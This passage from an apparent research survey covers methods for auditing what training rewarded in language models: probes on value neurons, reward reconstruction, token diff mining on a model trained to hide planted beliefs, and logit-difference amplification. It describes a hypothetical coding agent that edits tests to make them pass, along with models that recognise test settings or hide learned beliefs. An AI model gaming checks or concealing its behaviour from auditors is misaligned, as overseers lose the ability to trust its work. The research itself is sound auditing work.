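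They also tried the method on a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model that other researchers had trained to treat any mention of a fictitious company as a sign of testing. Prompts that mentioned the company scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher along the axis than prompts that suggested real use. Before that training, the two kinds of prompt scored almost the same. The model may have associated tests with reward, or it may have found the tests' requirements clearer.

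Xu and colleagues looked for individual neurons instead of a direction. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's activations whether the model's answer would be correct. They then removed the probe's least important inputs and found that less than 1% of the neurons were enough for the prediction. Before the model had written anything, predictions from these "value neurons" had an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone gave 0.62, so at that point the neurons added little to a crude guess about difficulty. By the end of the response, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

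The researchers then set 1% of the neurons in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero and measured the model's accuracy on MATH problems. They repeated this for four layers.

| Neurons set to zero | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2 |
| Value neurons | 20.3 |
| Random neurons | 74.6 |
| Neurons that best predict the next token | 76.4 |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6 |
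| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 65.8 |

Removing value neurons from one layer also cut accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 40 points, but changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points. The neurons clearly matter for reasoning, but this doesn't prove that the model uses them to represent value, because removing anything that reasoning depends on would have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that the chosen neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations.

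A second probe predicted how much each paragraph changed the chance of success, which for text is the paragraph's advantage. It relied on a similarly small set of neurons, which the researchers call "dopamine neurons" by analogy with the brain. Using this probe to choose among four continuations in the search gave 72.3% accuracy, compared with 66.1% for random choice and 63.5% for the log-ratio. Unlike the log-ratio, the probe was trained on sampled completions of MATH problems, so the comparison strongly favored it. The result still suggests that a model's activations can contain information about progress that is missing from its log-ratio.

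### What did training reward?

Even an exact log-ratio measures advantage only under the reward used in training. Suppose a coding agent is rewarded when all tests pass and learns to edit the tests. If the reference model would edit them 1% of the time and the trained model does so 50% of the time, the log-ratio is log 50, or about 3.9. A monitor that uses the log-ratio to find good steps would rate the edit very highly.

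The same high score is evidence for an auditor who wants to know what training rewarded. The auditor only has to assume that training made rewarded behaviour more likely, not that the reward was right. Several studies have used changes in a model's behaviour or probabilities as this kind of evidence.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the reward. They gave a separate network one response from the trained model and several from the original model, and trained it to pick out the trained model's response. In theory, the network's score approaches the log-ratio plus a constant for each prompt, so it matches the reward up to scale and a per-prompt constant. The method needs only text samples, not token probabilities.

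The researchers had trained the policies on five known reward models, so they could compare the reconstructed rewards with the true ones. The rank correlation was between 0.81 and 0.89. This is good evidence that a change in behaviour can reveal the reward for whole responses, but it doesn't test the scores of single steps.

They then split the reconstructed reward into features and looked for those that contributed unusually heavily to the reward in known examples of reward hacking. For a reward that favoured length, these features included restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding. For one that favoured harmlessness, they included stock refusals and hedging. The combined contribution of the suspicious features detected hacked responses with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward score. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of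 hacking, so it is less useful against an exploit that nobody has noticed.

Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that different rewards can produce the same behaviour. This is a general problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from what an agent does. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) had already applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models. To deal with the problem, *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates a range of plausible rewards instead of one. The range narrows as evidence accumulates, and the method identifies prompts where the inferred reward isn't trustworthy.

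Another approach looks for individual tokens that training made more likely. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran a model and its base version on ordinary web text and counted how often each token was among those with the largest logit increases. At any position in a text, the logit difference equals the log-ratio (without beta) plus a constant, so both rank the tokens in the same order.

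The test model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to believe 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, and then to hide those beliefs. The list contained tokens related to at least a third of the claims. "Chocolate", for example, matched a claim that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. Replacing the web text with Spanish or multilingual text added colour words to the list, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish.

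A word on the list is only a clue. "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, was also on it, but the word alone doesn't indicate that the claim was about nullable types or that reward models supposedly penalise them. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as a first step in an audit, followed by closer investigation. The experiment also used planted beliefs, so it doesn't show how well the method would find a habit that a model learned by exploiting its reward.

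An auditor can also exaggerate the change that training made and see what the model writes. *Model diff amplification*, a method from the interpretability company Goodfire, increases the difference between the logits before and after training. Suppose training raised the probability of a harmful token from 0.01% to 0.1% and left the other tokens almost unchanged. Adding the difference to the trained model's logits once raises the probability to about 1%, and adding it twice raises it to about 9%, which makes the behaviour common enough to notice. If the log-ratios were exact advantages, this would have the same effect on each choice as reducing beta while keeping the Q-values fixed. The amplified outputs would then preview what stronger optimization for the same scores might produce.

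*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) extrapolates in the other direction, from the fine-tuned model past the base model, so that failures fine-tuning has suppressed occur more often. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also proposes amplifying the differences between a fine-tuned model and its base, arguing that earlier comparisons of the two fail to isolate the unusual behaviour auditors want to find.

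None of these studies uses log-ratios to look for reward hacking in the individual steps of an agent trained by reinforcement learning. One could combine the log-ratio with an independent judgement of each step, then look for flaws in the reward where training made a step much more likely but a careful reviewer considers it bad. In the coding example, the step that edits the tests would have both a high log-ratio and a bad review.
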